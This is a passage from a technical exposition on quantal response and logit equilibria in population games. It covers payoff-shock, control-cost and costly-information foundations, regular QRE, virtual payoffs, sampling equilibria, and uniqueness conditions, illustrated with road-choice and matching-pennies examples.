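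If the individual shocks have continuous, strictly increasing distribution functions F_i, the problem is again deterministic. Players maximise y·r plus the sum over strategies of ∫ F_i⁻¹(t) dt, where t runs from 1 − y_i to 1, and an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game with these smoothed payoffs. If the shocks follow shifted exponential distributions, F_i(s) = 1 − θ_i exp(−s/η − 1) wherever this is positive, the integral equals −η y_i ln(y_i/θ_i), and the sum is exactly the KL penalty with reference distribution θ. Logit choice therefore requires extreme-value shocks only if the shocks are independent. If the shocks have uniform distributions of equal width, the penalty is quadratic, and poor strategies can have zero probability.

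The result depends on the strong assumption that the player is optimistic. If the player instead believed that all the shocks were always equal, the choice would be deterministic. The result is useful mainly because it shows how little can be inferred about the shocks from the choice rule.

### Control that takes effort

A person may know the best strategy and still fail to carry it out. In van Damme's *Control Costs* (1987), each player receives the game's payoff but also bears a cost that depends on how well he controls his actions. A penalty on y is then literally a cost. Hofbauer and Sandholm likewise interpret their function c(y) as a cost that is larger for distributions closer to a pure strategy.

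Van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*, work out a simple version. A player chooses a target strategy and the probability ε of slipping and playing a fixed error distribution instead. Making ε smaller takes effort, with a disutility δv(ε) that grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The player reduces ε until the marginal disutility equals L, the payoff loss from a slip. For v(ε) = ε − ln ε this gives ε = δ/(δ + L). With δ = 0.1, a slip that lowers the payoff by 1 has a probability of about 9%, and one that lowers it by 10 has a probability of about 1%.

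Mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer, as under logit choice, but their probability falls in proportion to 1/L when L is large, not exponentially. A preference for avoiding bad errors is therefore not enough to imply the logit rule, whose exponential form needs a cost based on entropy. *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (Mattsson and Weibull, 2000; journal version 2002) uses axioms to characterise a disutility of effort that yields the logit model as a special case. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) show that a model of costly reductions in randomness, a neural model and a direct description of the choice rule imply exactly the same behaviour, so choices that fit one fit all three.

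### Information that costs something

In Matějka and McKay's model, the agent carries out its choice without error but does not know the payoffs. There are several possible scenarios, each with its own payoff vector, and the agent has prior beliefs about how likely they are. Before choosing, the agent can investigate in any way, at a cost of η per unit of expected reduction in the entropy of those beliefs. This cost is roughly proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the agent must ask.

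The agent gains nothing from receiving two different signals that lead to the same action, so the cost of information equals η times the average, over scenarios, of D(y||θ), where y is the distribution of choices in a scenario and θ is the distribution of choices averaged over all scenarios. Given θ, the problem splits into one KL problem per scenario, each solved by the KL-regularised best response. The agent effectively picks θ too, rather than taking it as fixed in advance, to maximise the average over scenarios of the KL problem's value, η ln Σ_i θ_i exp(r_i/η).

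Suppose a train is worth 0.6 for certain and a bus is worth 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, with equal chances. For η = 0.5, the best reference θ puts about 31% on the bus, and the traveller takes it half the time when it is fast and 12% of the time when it is slow. For η = 1, the reference weight on the bus is only 9%. Above about η = 1.22 it is zero, and the traveller takes the train without checking whether the bus is fast. Here θ changes with η and a strategy's probability can fall to zero, neither of which happens with a fixed positive reference.

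If swapping the actions' labels leaves the prior unchanged, θ is uniform and the ordinary logit rule follows. This limits the account's support for logit choice in population games. Drivers who know from experience that road A is usually faster do not have such a prior, because they do not regard the roads as interchangeable. If they knew the equilibrium delays exactly, they would have nothing to investigate and would take the faster road. The account applies only if payoffs remain uncertain, for example because the weather or the number of drivers varies.

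The information-cost model also treats the red bus and the blue bus sensibly. A traveller who knows that the two are equally fast gives them together the weight that one bus would have had, and the train keeps its share. With a fixed θ, the modeller had to choose θ to get this result. Adding an option can even make an existing one more popular, perhaps because the new option makes it worthwhile to gather information that also bears on the old one. Matějka and McKay point out that no random-shock model allows such an increase.

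Recent papers generalise both the cost and the reference. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) replaces the entropy-based measure with a broader family and derives other choice rules, including one related to nested logit, which groups similar options. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) derives a logit rule with reference weights proportional to φ_i^α P_i^(1−α), where φ_i is how common option i's characteristics are, P_i is the agent's overall probability of choosing option i, and α lies between 0 and 1. When α = 0, the reference weights depend only on the agent's own choice probabilities, as in Matějka and McKay, and when α = 1, they depend only on how common the characteristics are in the environment.

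### Mistakes, welfare and the size of η

Under the shock account, a driver who takes the slower road has made the right choice, given everything the driver cares about. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2005) suggest that shocks may have a small influence on behaviour, or a large one if people value variety as much as the payoffs in the game. Either way, a planner who moved those drivers to road A would hurt them, whereas the move would help them if they had taken the slower road by mistake.

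The earlier example had payoffs (1, 0.5, 0), η = 1 and a uniform reference. If we add a fourth option with payoff 0, the choice probabilities are the same in every row of the table.

| Account of the deviations | Measure of welfare | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tastes | Expected highest total, E max(r_i + ε_i) | 1.680 | 1.851 |
| Errors that take no effort to limit | Average payoff, y·r | 0.660 | 0.556 |
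| Costly control | Average payoff minus KL penalty | 0.582 | 0.465 |

An extra option benefits the agent if the shocks are tastes, because it will sometimes be the agent's favourite. It harms the agent if it is just one more thing to choose by mistake. An inattentive agent who knew that the option was useless would never choose it, so adding it would have no effect. Mattsson and Weibull also note that their approach, unlike the usual random-shock model, adjusts the agent's utility for the number of alternatives.

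If the randomness in choice comes only from errors, raising a strategy's payoff can lower the agent's average payoff. With η = 0.25, raising the worst payoff in the example from 0 to 0.1 reduces the average payoff from 0.925 to 0.921, because the agent chooses that strategy more often. Even so, the payoff minus the KL penalty rises. Ke distinguishes tastes from mistakes by how people choose a menu before they choose an item from it. They should like long menus if their later choices will reflect tastes, and avoid menus full of bad options if they expect to make mistakes.

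The accounts also differ on whether η is constant. If the shocks are tastes of a fixed size, people choose the best option much more consistently when payoffs are ten times as large, and experience should not change η because there are no mistakes to correct. If the shocks are errors in judging payoffs, and a person misjudges every delay by about a tenth, the errors grow in proportion to the payoffs, so choice probabilities stay the same when payoffs are ten times as large. Practice would reduce these errors, as it might reduce the effort of control.

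When information is costly, the effect of higher stakes depends on the form of the cost. If each unit of information has a fixed cost, higher stakes lead the agent to learn more, exactly as a lower unit cost would. If the agent has a fixed capacity for information, η is the implicit price of that capacity and rises in proportion to the payoffs, so choices do not improve. Experience acts mostly by changing the prior, and this changes both θ and the amount left to learn. An η estimated in one setting therefore applies to another only under some of these accounts, and choice probabilities from a single setting are not enough to tell which account is right.

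## The quantal response equilibrium and how it differs from Nash equilibrium

A smooth choice rule describes how agents respond to given payoffs, but in a population game their responses also change the payoffs. Suppose the drivers in the two-road game follow the logit rule with η = 1 minute, and the population is at the Nash equilibrium, with 75% on road A. Both roads take 25 minutes, so drivers who reconsider split evenly between them. If the whole population were split evenly, road A would be 10 minutes faster, and almost every driver who reconsidered would take it. In both states, the logit rule gives a different share from the current one. At the 72.6% share from the payoff-shock example, road A is 0.97 minutes faster and the rule gives 72.6% again, so this state is a quantal response equilibrium.

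### Definition and existence

Let C(r) be the distribution that a smooth choice rule assigns to the payoff vector r. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a state x with

x = C(F(x)).

For the KL-regularised best response, this condition is

x_i = θ_i exp(F_i(x)/η) / Σ_j θ_j exp(F_j(x)/η) for every strategy i.

The shares appear on both sides of the equation, so there is usually no explicit solution and we have to solve for x numerically. With several populations, each population's shares satisfy their own equation, and the payoffs in it depend on the whole state.

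McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced QRE for games with a finite number of players. Each player chooses based on relative expected payoffs and assumes that the others do the same. They proved that an equilibrium exists, and the argument carries over to population games. The map from x to C(F(x)) is continuous because F and C are, and it sends the set of states, which is closed, bounded and convex, into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, the map has a fixed point, and any fixed point is a QRE.

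With two strategies, a graph can show that an equilibrium exists. It plots the share that the rule assigns to strategy 1 against that strategy's current share. The curve starts above the diagonal, because the rule gives strategy 1 some probability even when nobody uses it, and ends below the diagonal, because the rule gives strategy 2 some probability even when everyone uses strategy 1. A continuous curve must therefore cross the diagonal, and each crossing is an equilibrium. There may be more than one, depending on η.

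### Names, and how much they cover

QRE is the general term, and the logit equilibrium, the QRE of the logit rule, is by far the most common version (Osawa 2026, *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*). In population games, Hofbauer and Sandholm use "perturbed equilibrium" for a state that reproduces itself when agents maximise payoffs plus random shocks. Park and Leonard call the equilibria of the KL rule "perturbed Nash equilibria", although these are usually not Nash equilibria of the original game.

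Without restrictions on the payoff shocks, QRE predicts nothing. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that a QRE with freely chosen shocks can reproduce any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show how this can happen in a single decision. Suppose option 1 pays 1 and option 2 pays 2. Option 2 has no shock, and the shock to option 1 is 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, but the agent picks option 1, the worse option, nine times in ten.

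Goeree and his co-authors define a regular QRE by four conditions on the choice rule. Every strategy has positive probability, the probabilities vary smoothly with payoffs, a strategy's probability rises with its own payoff, and a better strategy is always more likely than a worse one. Independent shocks with the same distribution produce a choice rule that meets all four conditions if the shocks can take any value, so the logit equilibrium is regular.

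The KL rule with an uneven reference violates the last condition. In the earlier example with θ = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and η = 1, the worst strategy was chosen most often. The reference also brings back the problem that Haile and his co-authors identified. For any state x in which every strategy is in use, setting θ_i proportional to x_i exp(−F_i(x)/η) makes x itself the KL response to F(x). A KL-regularised equilibrium therefore makes a testable prediction only if θ comes from a source other than the behaviour being explained, such as earlier choices or a uniform default.

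### Virtual payoffs

Taking logarithms in the equilibrium condition and rearranging gives

F_i(x) − η ln(x_i/θ_i) = η ln Z(x) for every i,

where Z(x) is the denominator of the choice rule. The left-hand side is the virtual payoff of strategy i. The right-hand side is the same for every strategy, so all strategies have equal virtual payoffs at x. This makes x a Nash equilibrium of the game with virtual payoffs.

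The converse also holds. As x_i approaches zero, the term −η ln(x_i/θ_i) grows without limit, so players in the altered game always gain by switching to an unused strategy. At a Nash equilibrium of that game, every strategy is therefore in use and earns the same virtual payoff c. Solving F_i(x) − η ln(x_i/θ_i) = c gives x_i = θ_i exp((F_i(x) − c)/η), and requiring the shares to sum to one gives the KL rule.

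In the two-road example with η = 1 and a uniform reference, the equilibrium delays are 24.51 minutes on road A and 25.49 minutes on road B. The extra terms are −ln(0.726/0.5) = −0.37 for road A and −ln(0.274/0.5) = 0.60 for road B. Adding these to the negative delays gives both roads a virtual payoff of −24.89.

The extra term works like crowding, since it lowers a strategy's payoff when the strategy's share of users is above its reference share and raises the payoff when it is below. Osawa mentions an application in spatial economics where the crowding is literal, as households that move into a location make it less appealing. The virtual game also makes it possible to apply the tools for Nash equilibrium to QRE.

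Potential games show how useful this is. If F is the gradient of f, the virtual payoffs are, up to a constant shared by all strategies, the gradient of

f(x) − η D(x||θ).

The KL-regularised equilibria are therefore the critical points of this regularised potential on the set of states. With several populations, one subtracts a KL term for each. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove the corresponding result for general payoff shocks, replacing the KL term with the penalty that represents the shocks. In the two-road game, f is concave and −η D is strictly concave, so the regularised potential has a single peak, at 72.6%.

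A critical point of the regularised potential need not be a maximum. In the coordination game with F(x) = (x_1, 2x_2), a uniform reference and η = 0.2, the regularised potential has maxima where strategy 1's share is about 0.00005 and 0.9925, and a minimum at about 0.735. The minimum corresponds to the mixed Nash equilibrium at 2/3, but is further from an even split, even though the penalty favours even splits. This is because, at a critical point, more than half of the agents choose strategy 1 only if it earns more than strategy 2, which requires its share to exceed 2/3.

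### When a Nash equilibrium is also a KL-regularised equilibrium

Let x* be a Nash equilibrium in which every strategy is in use. All strategies then earn the same payoff at x*. The KL rule returns θ whenever payoffs are equal, so the response to x* is θ for every value of η. Therefore x* is a KL-regularised equilibrium if and only if θ = x*.

A Nash equilibrium that leaves some strategy unused, such as a pure one, cannot be a KL-regularised equilibrium, because the KL rule gives every strategy positive probability. If a KL-regularised equilibrium x is also a Nash equilibrium, all strategies must therefore earn the same payoff, so x equals θ and the KL penalty is zero.

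With a uniform reference, a Nash equilibrium is also a logit equilibrium only if it splits the population evenly among the strategies. The Nash equilibria of Hawk and Dove, (1/2, 1/2), and of Rock-Paper-Scissors are even splits, and they are logit equilibria for every η. In the two-road game, the Nash equilibrium is a logit equilibrium when the reference is also (3/4, 1/4), meaning that drivers take road A three times in four by default.

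Setting θ = x* directly requires already knowing x*, and other regularised equilibria may still exist. In the coordination game with θ = (2/3, 1/3) and η = 0.2, the state (2/3, 1/3) is a regularised equilibrium, but so are states with about 0.01% and 99.6% of agents on strategy 1.

### Dominated strategies

A strictly dominated strategy earns less than some other strategy at every state, so nobody uses it in a Nash equilibrium, but some players use it in every QRE. If one of two strategies always pays 1 less than the other and η = 0.5, the logit rule gives the worse strategy a share of 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 11.9%. Goeree and colleagues, in their 2018 primer, apply the rule to a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by at least 4. With a precision of 0.4 (η = 2.5), about 16% of players cooperate.

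A minimum level of use for every strategy can matter a great deal in large groups, as in the volunteer's dilemma, which the primer also covers. Groups of N agents form at random from a large population. Volunteering costs 0.2, and everyone in the group gets 0.8 if at least one member volunteers. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, an agent's N − 1 fellow members all stay out with probability 1/4, so the probability that nobody volunteers is (1/4)^(N/(N−1)). This is about 6% in groups of two and 22% in groups of twelve, and it approaches 25% as groups get larger.

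Under the logit rule with η = 0.1, the result reverses for large groups. The payoff from volunteering is at most 0.2 below the payoff from staying out, so at least 11.9% of agents volunteer in a group of any size. The chance that nobody volunteers is about 11% in groups of two, 6% in groups of twelve and 1% in groups of thirty.

Removing a dominated strategy can change the quantal response equilibrium, because some agents play that strategy and their play affects everyone else's payoffs. By contrast, removing a strictly dominated strategy never changes the Nash equilibria.

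### The scale of payoffs

Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, since the best strategy at each state is still the best. A KL-regularised equilibrium changes, because multiplying payoffs by a number has the same effect on the choice rule as dividing η by that number. Paying drivers for their time at a higher rate would bring their logit equilibrium closer to the Nash equilibrium.

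Adding the same constant to every strategy's payoff changes neither kind of equilibrium. A regular QRE cannot be invariant to both adding a constant and rescaling payoffs. With two strategies, a choice rule that is invariant to added constants depends only on the payoff gap. If it were also invariant to scale, a gap of 0.001 would give the same choice probabilities as a gap of 1. By continuity, a gap of zero would also give these probabilities, so the rule would not respond to payoffs.

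One must therefore choose whether the rule's probabilities should stay the same when payoffs are rescaled or when a constant is added to them. Goeree and colleagues discuss a power version of the Luce ratio rule, with choice probabilities proportional to π_i^(1/μ), where π_i is the payoff to strategy i and μ measures noise. Rescaling payoffs leaves these probabilities unchanged, but adding a constant does not. Goeree and colleagues consider this rule more plausible when stakes vary widely, because errors then tend to grow with the stakes.

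### Duplicate strategies

The red bus/blue bus problem also arises in equilibrium. If two strategies always have equal payoffs and the modeller lists the first one twice, its total logit share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With KL-regularised best responses, dividing the first strategy's reference weight between the copies keeps its total share at 1/2. Splitting the weight this way preserves every KL-regularised equilibrium, because the copies' terms in the choice formula add up to the original strategy's term.

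If a strategy is duplicated, agents in a Nash equilibrium can divide themselves between the copies in any way, but the total share choosing it is the same as before. Some game theorists treat this property as a requirement. For example, Govindan and Wilson, in *Sufficient conditions for stable equilibria*, require that a selected set of Nash equilibria not change when redundant strategies are added to the game. A logit equilibrium, however, depends on how the modeller lists the options. In games that unfold in stages, it also depends on how the modeller divides the decisions. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) finds that the stage-by-stage version of QRE departs systematically from the principle that equivalent descriptions of a game should have the same solution.

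Two roads are easy to count, but when a driver has hundreds of nearly identical routes across a city, the uniform reference is a strong assumption about how people group them.

### Matching pennies with unequal stakes

A game between two populations, Row and Column, shows how the two equilibria differ. Row agents choose U or D, Column agents choose L or R, and each agent meets a random member of the other population. A Row agent gets 4 at (U, L), 1 at (D, R) and 0 otherwise. A Column agent gets 1 at (U, R) and (D, L), and 0 otherwise.

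Let p be the share of Row that plays U and q the share of Column that plays L. The payoffs are 4q to U, 1 − q to D, 1 − p to L and p to R. In a Nash equilibrium both populations must be indifferent. Row is indifferent if 4q = 1 − q, which gives q = 0.2, and Column is indifferent if 1 − p = p, which gives p = 0.5. With a uniform reference, the logit equilibrium solves

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (5q − 1)/η, ln(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2p)/η.

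| Equilibrium | Share on U | Share on L | Payoff to U | Payoff to D | Row's average payoff | Column's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, η = 2 | 0.657 | 0.461 | 1.84 | 0.54 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Logit, η = 0.5 | 0.719 | 0.294 | 1.18 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| Logit, η = 0.1 | 0.568 | 0.205 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Nash | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the logit equilibria, the strategies in use earn different payoffs. Both populations also earn more on average than at the Nash equilibrium, even though neither maximises exactly. Row gains because Column plays L more than a fifth of the time, and Column gains because more than half of Row plays U, so R pays well. Both can gain because the game is not zero-sum.

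If Row's payoff at (U, L) rises from 4 to 9, the Nash share on U stays at 0.5 and the Nash share on L falls from 0.2 to 0.1. In the logit equilibrium with η = 0.5, the share on U rises from 0.719 to 0.861, and the share on L falls from 0.294 to 0.191.

The higher prize does not change the Nash share on U, because Column's indifference determines that share and depends only on Column's payoffs. The higher prize makes U more attractive, so Column moves away from L until U is no better than D. In the logit equilibrium, fewer than half of Column's agents play L only if L pays less than R, which requires more than half of Row's agents to play U. The further Column's share on L falls below half, the higher the share on U must be. By the second equation, the share on U exceeds the share on D by 2p − 1 = η ln((1 − q)/q), which becomes small when η does.

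Goeree and colleagues prove this result for every regular QRE of a similar game, so it does not depend on the logit formula. Row's response to q slopes upwards and Column's response to p slopes downwards, so the two curves cross exactly once. A larger prize raises Row's curve at every q, which moves the crossing along Column's curve to a higher p and a lower q. People in laboratory versions of the game respond to their own payoffs in the same direction.

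The four conditions for a regular QRE also limit where the crossing can be. In the game with the payoff of 4, p must lie between 0.5 and 1 and q between 0.2 and 0.5, which is 15% of all combinations of p and q. If each population has its own noise level, the logit rule can produce every point in that region. With a single η for both, the possible equilibria form a curve. An uneven reference θ allows other equilibria. For example, if θ is (0.5, 0.5) for Row and (0.2, 0.8) for Column, the Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium at every η.

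### Trembling hands and approximate equilibria

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfection, from 1975, also allows for imperfect choice, but uses it to rule out some Nash equilibria. It supposes that players choose every strategy with at least some tiny probability, and keeps only the Nash equilibria that are limits of equilibria under this constraint as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. These trembles need not depend on payoffs, and they disappear from the final prediction. In a QRE, players make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff, and errors remain part of the prediction.

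Suppose two matched agents each get a payoff of 1 if both choose strategy 1, and 0 otherwise, so F(x) = (x_1, 0). If everyone chooses strategy 2, nobody can gain by switching, so this state is a Nash equilibrium. It is not trembling-hand perfect, because strategy 1 has the higher payoff if even a few agents choose it by mistake. The only perfect equilibrium has everyone on strategy 1. Strategy 1 never has the lower payoff, so the logit rule always puts at least half of the agents on it, which also excludes the state with everyone on strategy 2. But the logit equilibrium depends on η, with 65.9% of agents on strategy 1 for η = 1 and 99.3% for η = 0.2.

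QRE and Nash equilibrium come closer together as η shrinks to zero. Velez and Brown (2023), in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium*, study the Nash equilibria that are limits of regular QRE as players become more and more precise. This set, like Selten's, is a refinement, meaning a selection of Nash equilibria. A QRE at a fixed η is not a refinement, since it is usually not a Nash equilibrium.

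A state x is an ε-equilibrium if no distribution z earns over ε more than x does, so that z·F(x) − x·F(x) ≤ ε for every z. Every KL-regularised equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium with ε = η ln(1/θ_b), where b is a best strategy at x, because the limit on lost payoff from the analysis of the choice rule also applies at equilibrium. In matching pennies with η = 0.5, this limit is 0.35 for each population, and the actual losses are about 0.13.

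An ε-equilibrium need not be a QRE, because limiting how much agents lose does not make them choose in the way a QRE specifies. In the two-road game, drivers lose 0.27 minutes on average in the logit equilibrium with η = 1. Every state with between 72.5% and 75.9% of drivers on road A is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.27. These states include the Nash equilibrium and some in which most drivers take the slower road, which cannot happen in a logit equilibrium.

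### Agents who see only a few others

All the equilibria so far assume that agents respond to F(x), the payoffs at the true population state, though shocks or control costs may also affect their choices. In Osawa's model, each agent instead observes k randomly drawn members of the population, takes the shares w in the sample for the true state, and applies the logit rule to F(w). A state is a sampling logit equilibrium if the average of these choices over all possible samples equals the state itself. Such an equilibrium exists for every k and every η > 0, again by Brouwer's theorem, and approaches a logit equilibrium as k grows.

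Seeing only a few other drivers' choices can shift the equilibrium substantially. Suppose each driver in the two-road game, with η = 1 minute, sees the choices of ten others. A driver who sees seven of them on road A infers that road A is 2 minutes faster, and one who sees eight infers that it is 2 minutes slower. In equilibrium 67.5% of drivers take road A, compared with 72.6% at full information and 75% at the Nash equilibrium. Road A is then 3 minutes faster than road B, compared with 0.97 minutes at full information. If each driver sees only one other, drivers almost always take the road that the other driver did not, and the population splits evenly.

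Osawa traces the distortion to two sources and shows that, for large samples, adding a term for each to the payoffs gives a virtual game whose logit equilibria approximate the sampling equilibria. One of them, the variance premium, arises because choice weights are exponential in payoffs. Overestimating a payoff raises a strategy's weight by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so strategies with more variable estimates gain weight on average. In games with two strategies and linear payoffs, the premium always favours the strategy with the lower payoff, which adds to the errors that logit choice already allows.

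The curvature premium arises when payoffs are nonlinear. In Osawa's example, F(x) = (−x_1, −2x_2²), the even split is both the Nash equilibrium and the logit equilibrium for every η. With samples of ten, the average estimate of the second payoff at the even split is −0.55, while the true value is −0.5, because a sampled share above one half raises the square more than an equally distant share below one half lowers it. Sampling therefore makes strategy 2 look worse than it is and moves the equilibrium to one where more than half of the population plays strategy 1.

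Small samples can also eliminate equilibria. With full information, the coordination game F(x) = (x_1, 2x_2) has three logit equilibria at η = 0.2. If each agent observes two others, only the equilibrium with almost everyone on strategy 2 remains. An agent who sees one user of each strategy infers an even split, where strategy 2 has twice the payoff of strategy 1. Even a few users of strategy 2 therefore attract more, so a population that starts almost entirely on strategy 1 drifts away from it. Osawa proves more generally that if one of two strategies in a coordination game is the best response whenever at least one of the k observed agents uses it, the equilibrium is unique for every η > 0. As η approaches zero, this equilibrium converges to the state in which everyone uses that strategy.

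The required sample size k depends on η, because agents with small η react strongly to small errors in their estimates. The approximation by a virtual game needs kη² to be large, which means samples in the hundreds when η = 0.1 and payoffs are of ordinary size. If k grows and η shrinks so that η√k approaches a positive constant, the two sources of noise remain comparable in size. In games with linear payoffs, the equilibrium near a fully mixed Nash equilibrium then approaches it at a rate of 1/√k.

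These results depend on how agents use what they see. The curvature premium arises because agents treat their sample as if it were the whole population, and Osawa notes that a different way of estimating payoffs could change or remove it. The logit equilibrium's assumption about information is reasonable for drivers who read current delays on an accurate, up-to-date display, because they do not need to infer the delays from other drivers' choices.

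## What the regularisation strength does to equilibrium play

A KL-regularised equilibrium lies close to the reference distribution θ when η is very large and close to some Nash equilibrium when η is very small. In between, its behaviour depends on the game. In the two-road game, the share on road A rises smoothly from one half to three quarters as η falls. In a coordination game, extra equilibria appear as η falls, and the path that starts at θ can end at a Nash equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one.

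### The distance from Nash equilibrium

At a KL-regularised equilibrium x, every strategy has the same virtual payoff, F_i(x) − η ln(x_i/θ_i). Let b be a best strategy at x. Comparing its virtual payoff with that of any strategy j gives

F_b(x) − F_j(x) = η ln(x_b/θ_b) − η ln(x_j/θ_j).

The left-hand side is what a user of strategy j would gain by switching to b. Averaging over the population, with weights x_j, turns the last term into the KL divergence:

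F_b(x) − x·F(x) = η [ln(x_b/θ_b) − D(x||θ)] ≤ η ln(1/θ_b).

Because x_b is at most one and the divergence is never negative, the lost payoff has the same limit as for a single decision, which is η ln n when the reference is uniform over n strategies.

An equilibrium never reaches this limit, because when x_b is close to one, the divergence is close to ln(1/θ_b) and the two terms cancel. With a uniform reference over n strategies, the largest possible average gain is ηL, where L solves Le^L = (n − 1)/e. In units of η, this is 0.28 for two strategies, 1.10 for ten and 2.63 for a hundred, while the limit, ln n, is 0.69, 2.30 and 4.61. The maximum occurs when all the inferior strategies trail the best one by the same amount.

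The limit applies to the average agent, and some agents could gain more by switching. In the two-road game with η = 1 minute, drivers lose 0.27 minutes on average, but those on road B would save 0.97 minutes by switching, which is more than η ln 2 = 0.69. Few agents could make gains that are large compared with η, because the first formula implies that a strategy's share falls exponentially with its payoff disadvantage. With a uniform reference, the share of agents who could gain g or more is at most (n − 1) exp(−g/η). With ten strategies, at most about four agents in ten thousand could gain 10η or more.

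Even when the loss in payoff is small, the shares can be far from those of a Nash equilibrium. How quickly they approach it as η falls depends on the kind of equilibrium. Near a pure Nash equilibrium at which every deviation lowers the payoff, the other strategies' shares vanish exponentially. Near a mixed Nash equilibrium, payoffs are almost equal, so agents have little reason to correct an imbalance, and the error usually shrinks only in proportion to η. For the two roads, the equilibrium condition is 30 − 40x_A = η ln(x_A/x_B). Close to the Nash equilibrium the logarithm is about ln 3, so x_A ≈ 0.75 − 0.0275η. The shares can also move away from their Nash values before approaching them. In matching pennies with unequal stakes, the share on U rose to about 0.72 before returning to its Nash value of 0.5.

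### Limits as η goes to zero

If equilibria for a sequence of η values shrinking to zero converge to a state x*, then x* is a Nash equilibrium. By the bound above, no distribution z earns more than η ln(1/θ_min) above the average payoff at an equilibrium for η, where θ_min is the smallest reference weight. Payoffs are continuous, so in the limit z·F(x*) ≤ x*·F(x*) for every z. The set of states is closed and bounded, so every such sequence of equilibria has a convergent subsequence.

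Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, proves the same result for other smooth rules, provided that the probability of a worse strategy vanishes relative to that of a better one as precision grows. The result can fail without this condition, even for a regular QRE. Suppose drivers follow the logit rule half the time and choose a road uniformly at random otherwise. If road B takes 35 minutes when empty, the only Nash equilibrium has everyone on road A. Under this rule, however, at least a quarter of drivers take road B at every level of precision.

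Some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria. We can describe Zhang's example, which involves punishment, with two populations. Members of the first choose whether to contribute, which costs them 1 and benefits a partner. Members of the second choose whether to be punishers, who pay 1 to fine a partner 5 for not contributing. In one Nash equilibrium, nobody contributes and nobody punishes. In a continuum of others, everyone contributes and at least 20% of the second population are punishers. Any such share is consistent with Nash equilibrium because punishers never have to pay when everyone contributes.

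Logit equilibria approach only two states in that continuum, those with 50% and 20% punishers. If 80% were punishers, failing to contribute would mean an expected fine of 4 to avoid a cost of 1, so the share who fail to contribute would be about exp(−3/η). The expected cost of being a punisher would be about the same, which is tiny even compared with η. The logit rule responds to such a small payoff difference with an even split, so the share of punishers would move from 80% to one half. This argument does not apply at 20%, because contributing and not contributing then pay the same and the number of non-contributors shrinks much more slowly as η falls.

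### How many equilibria there are

In a contractive game there is exactly one KL-regularised equilibrium for every η. Suppose that x and w are both equilibria for the same η and θ. Subtracting one set of virtual payoffs from the other shows that F_i(x) − F_i(w) equals η(ln x_i − ln w_i) plus a constant that is the same for all strategies. If we multiply by x_i − w_i and add up, the constant drops out:

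(x − w)·(F(x) − F(w)) = η Σ_i (x_i − w_i)(ln x_i − ln w_i).

The logarithm is increasing, so every term on the right is positive unless x_i = w_i. The left-hand side cannot be positive in a contractive game, so x and w must be the same state, even if the game has many Nash equilibria.

Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove a version of this result for several players whose costs are linear in everyone's choices. They use it to design subsidies and tolls. For example, a planner who wants to steer two vehicles away from a collision needs incentives that leave only one equilibrium, because if there were two, each driver might expect a different one. Yu and colleagues therefore search only among cost matrices that satisfy a condition like contractiveness.

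Coordination games have the opposite kind of feedback, because a strategy becomes more attractive as more agents use it. In the simplest case there are two strategies and each pays the share of agents who use it, so F(x) = (x_1, x_2). Let m = x_1 − x_2 be the gap between the shares, which is also the gap between the payoffs. The logit rule requires ln(x_1/x_2) = m/η, and since x_1 = (1 + m)/2 and x_2 = (1 − m)/2, this is the same as

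m = tanh(m/(2η)).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that passes through the origin with slope one and flattens as it approaches 1 and −1. The right-hand side therefore has slope 1/(2η) at m = 0. If η is at least 0.5, this slope is at most one, so the curve stays below the line m for all positive m and the even split is the only equilibrium. If η is below 0.5, the curve starts above the line and later falls below it, so there is one positive solution and, by symmetry, one negative solution.

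As η falls below the threshold, two new equilibria branch off from the even split and move away from it quickly. At η = 0.49 the larger share is already 0.62, and at η = 0.4 it is 0.855. At η = 0.25 the three equilibrium shares on strategy 1 are 0.979, 0.5 and 0.021. Above the threshold, the two pure Nash equilibria have no counterpart among the logit equilibria. Agents with η = 0.6 still favour the majority's strategy, but too weakly to sustain the majority.

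### A general threshold for uniqueness

The number 0.5 comes from a bound that applies to every game with affine payoffs, F(x) = Wx + b, where W is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves that the logit equilibrium is unique if

(1/η) ‖W‖_T < 2.

Here ‖W‖_T measures how strongly a change in the shares affects payoff differences. It is the largest factor by which a vector v whose entries sum to zero can be lengthened by applying W and then subtracting the average entry from each entry of the result. The entries of v sum to zero because changes in the shares always do, and the average is subtracted because a payoff change that is equal for all strategies has no effect on choice. In the pure coordination game, this operation leaves v unchanged, so the norm is 1 and the condition is η > 0.5.

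The proof compares two different states x and w before and after one round of responses. The payoff differences at the two states are at most ‖W‖_T times as far apart as the states. The logit response changes by at most 1/(2η) times the change in payoffs, a bound Nair proved for softmax. One round therefore multiplies the distance between the states by at most ‖W‖_T/(2η). If this factor is below one, x and w cannot both be equilibria, because a round leaves equilibria in place but would bring x and w closer together.

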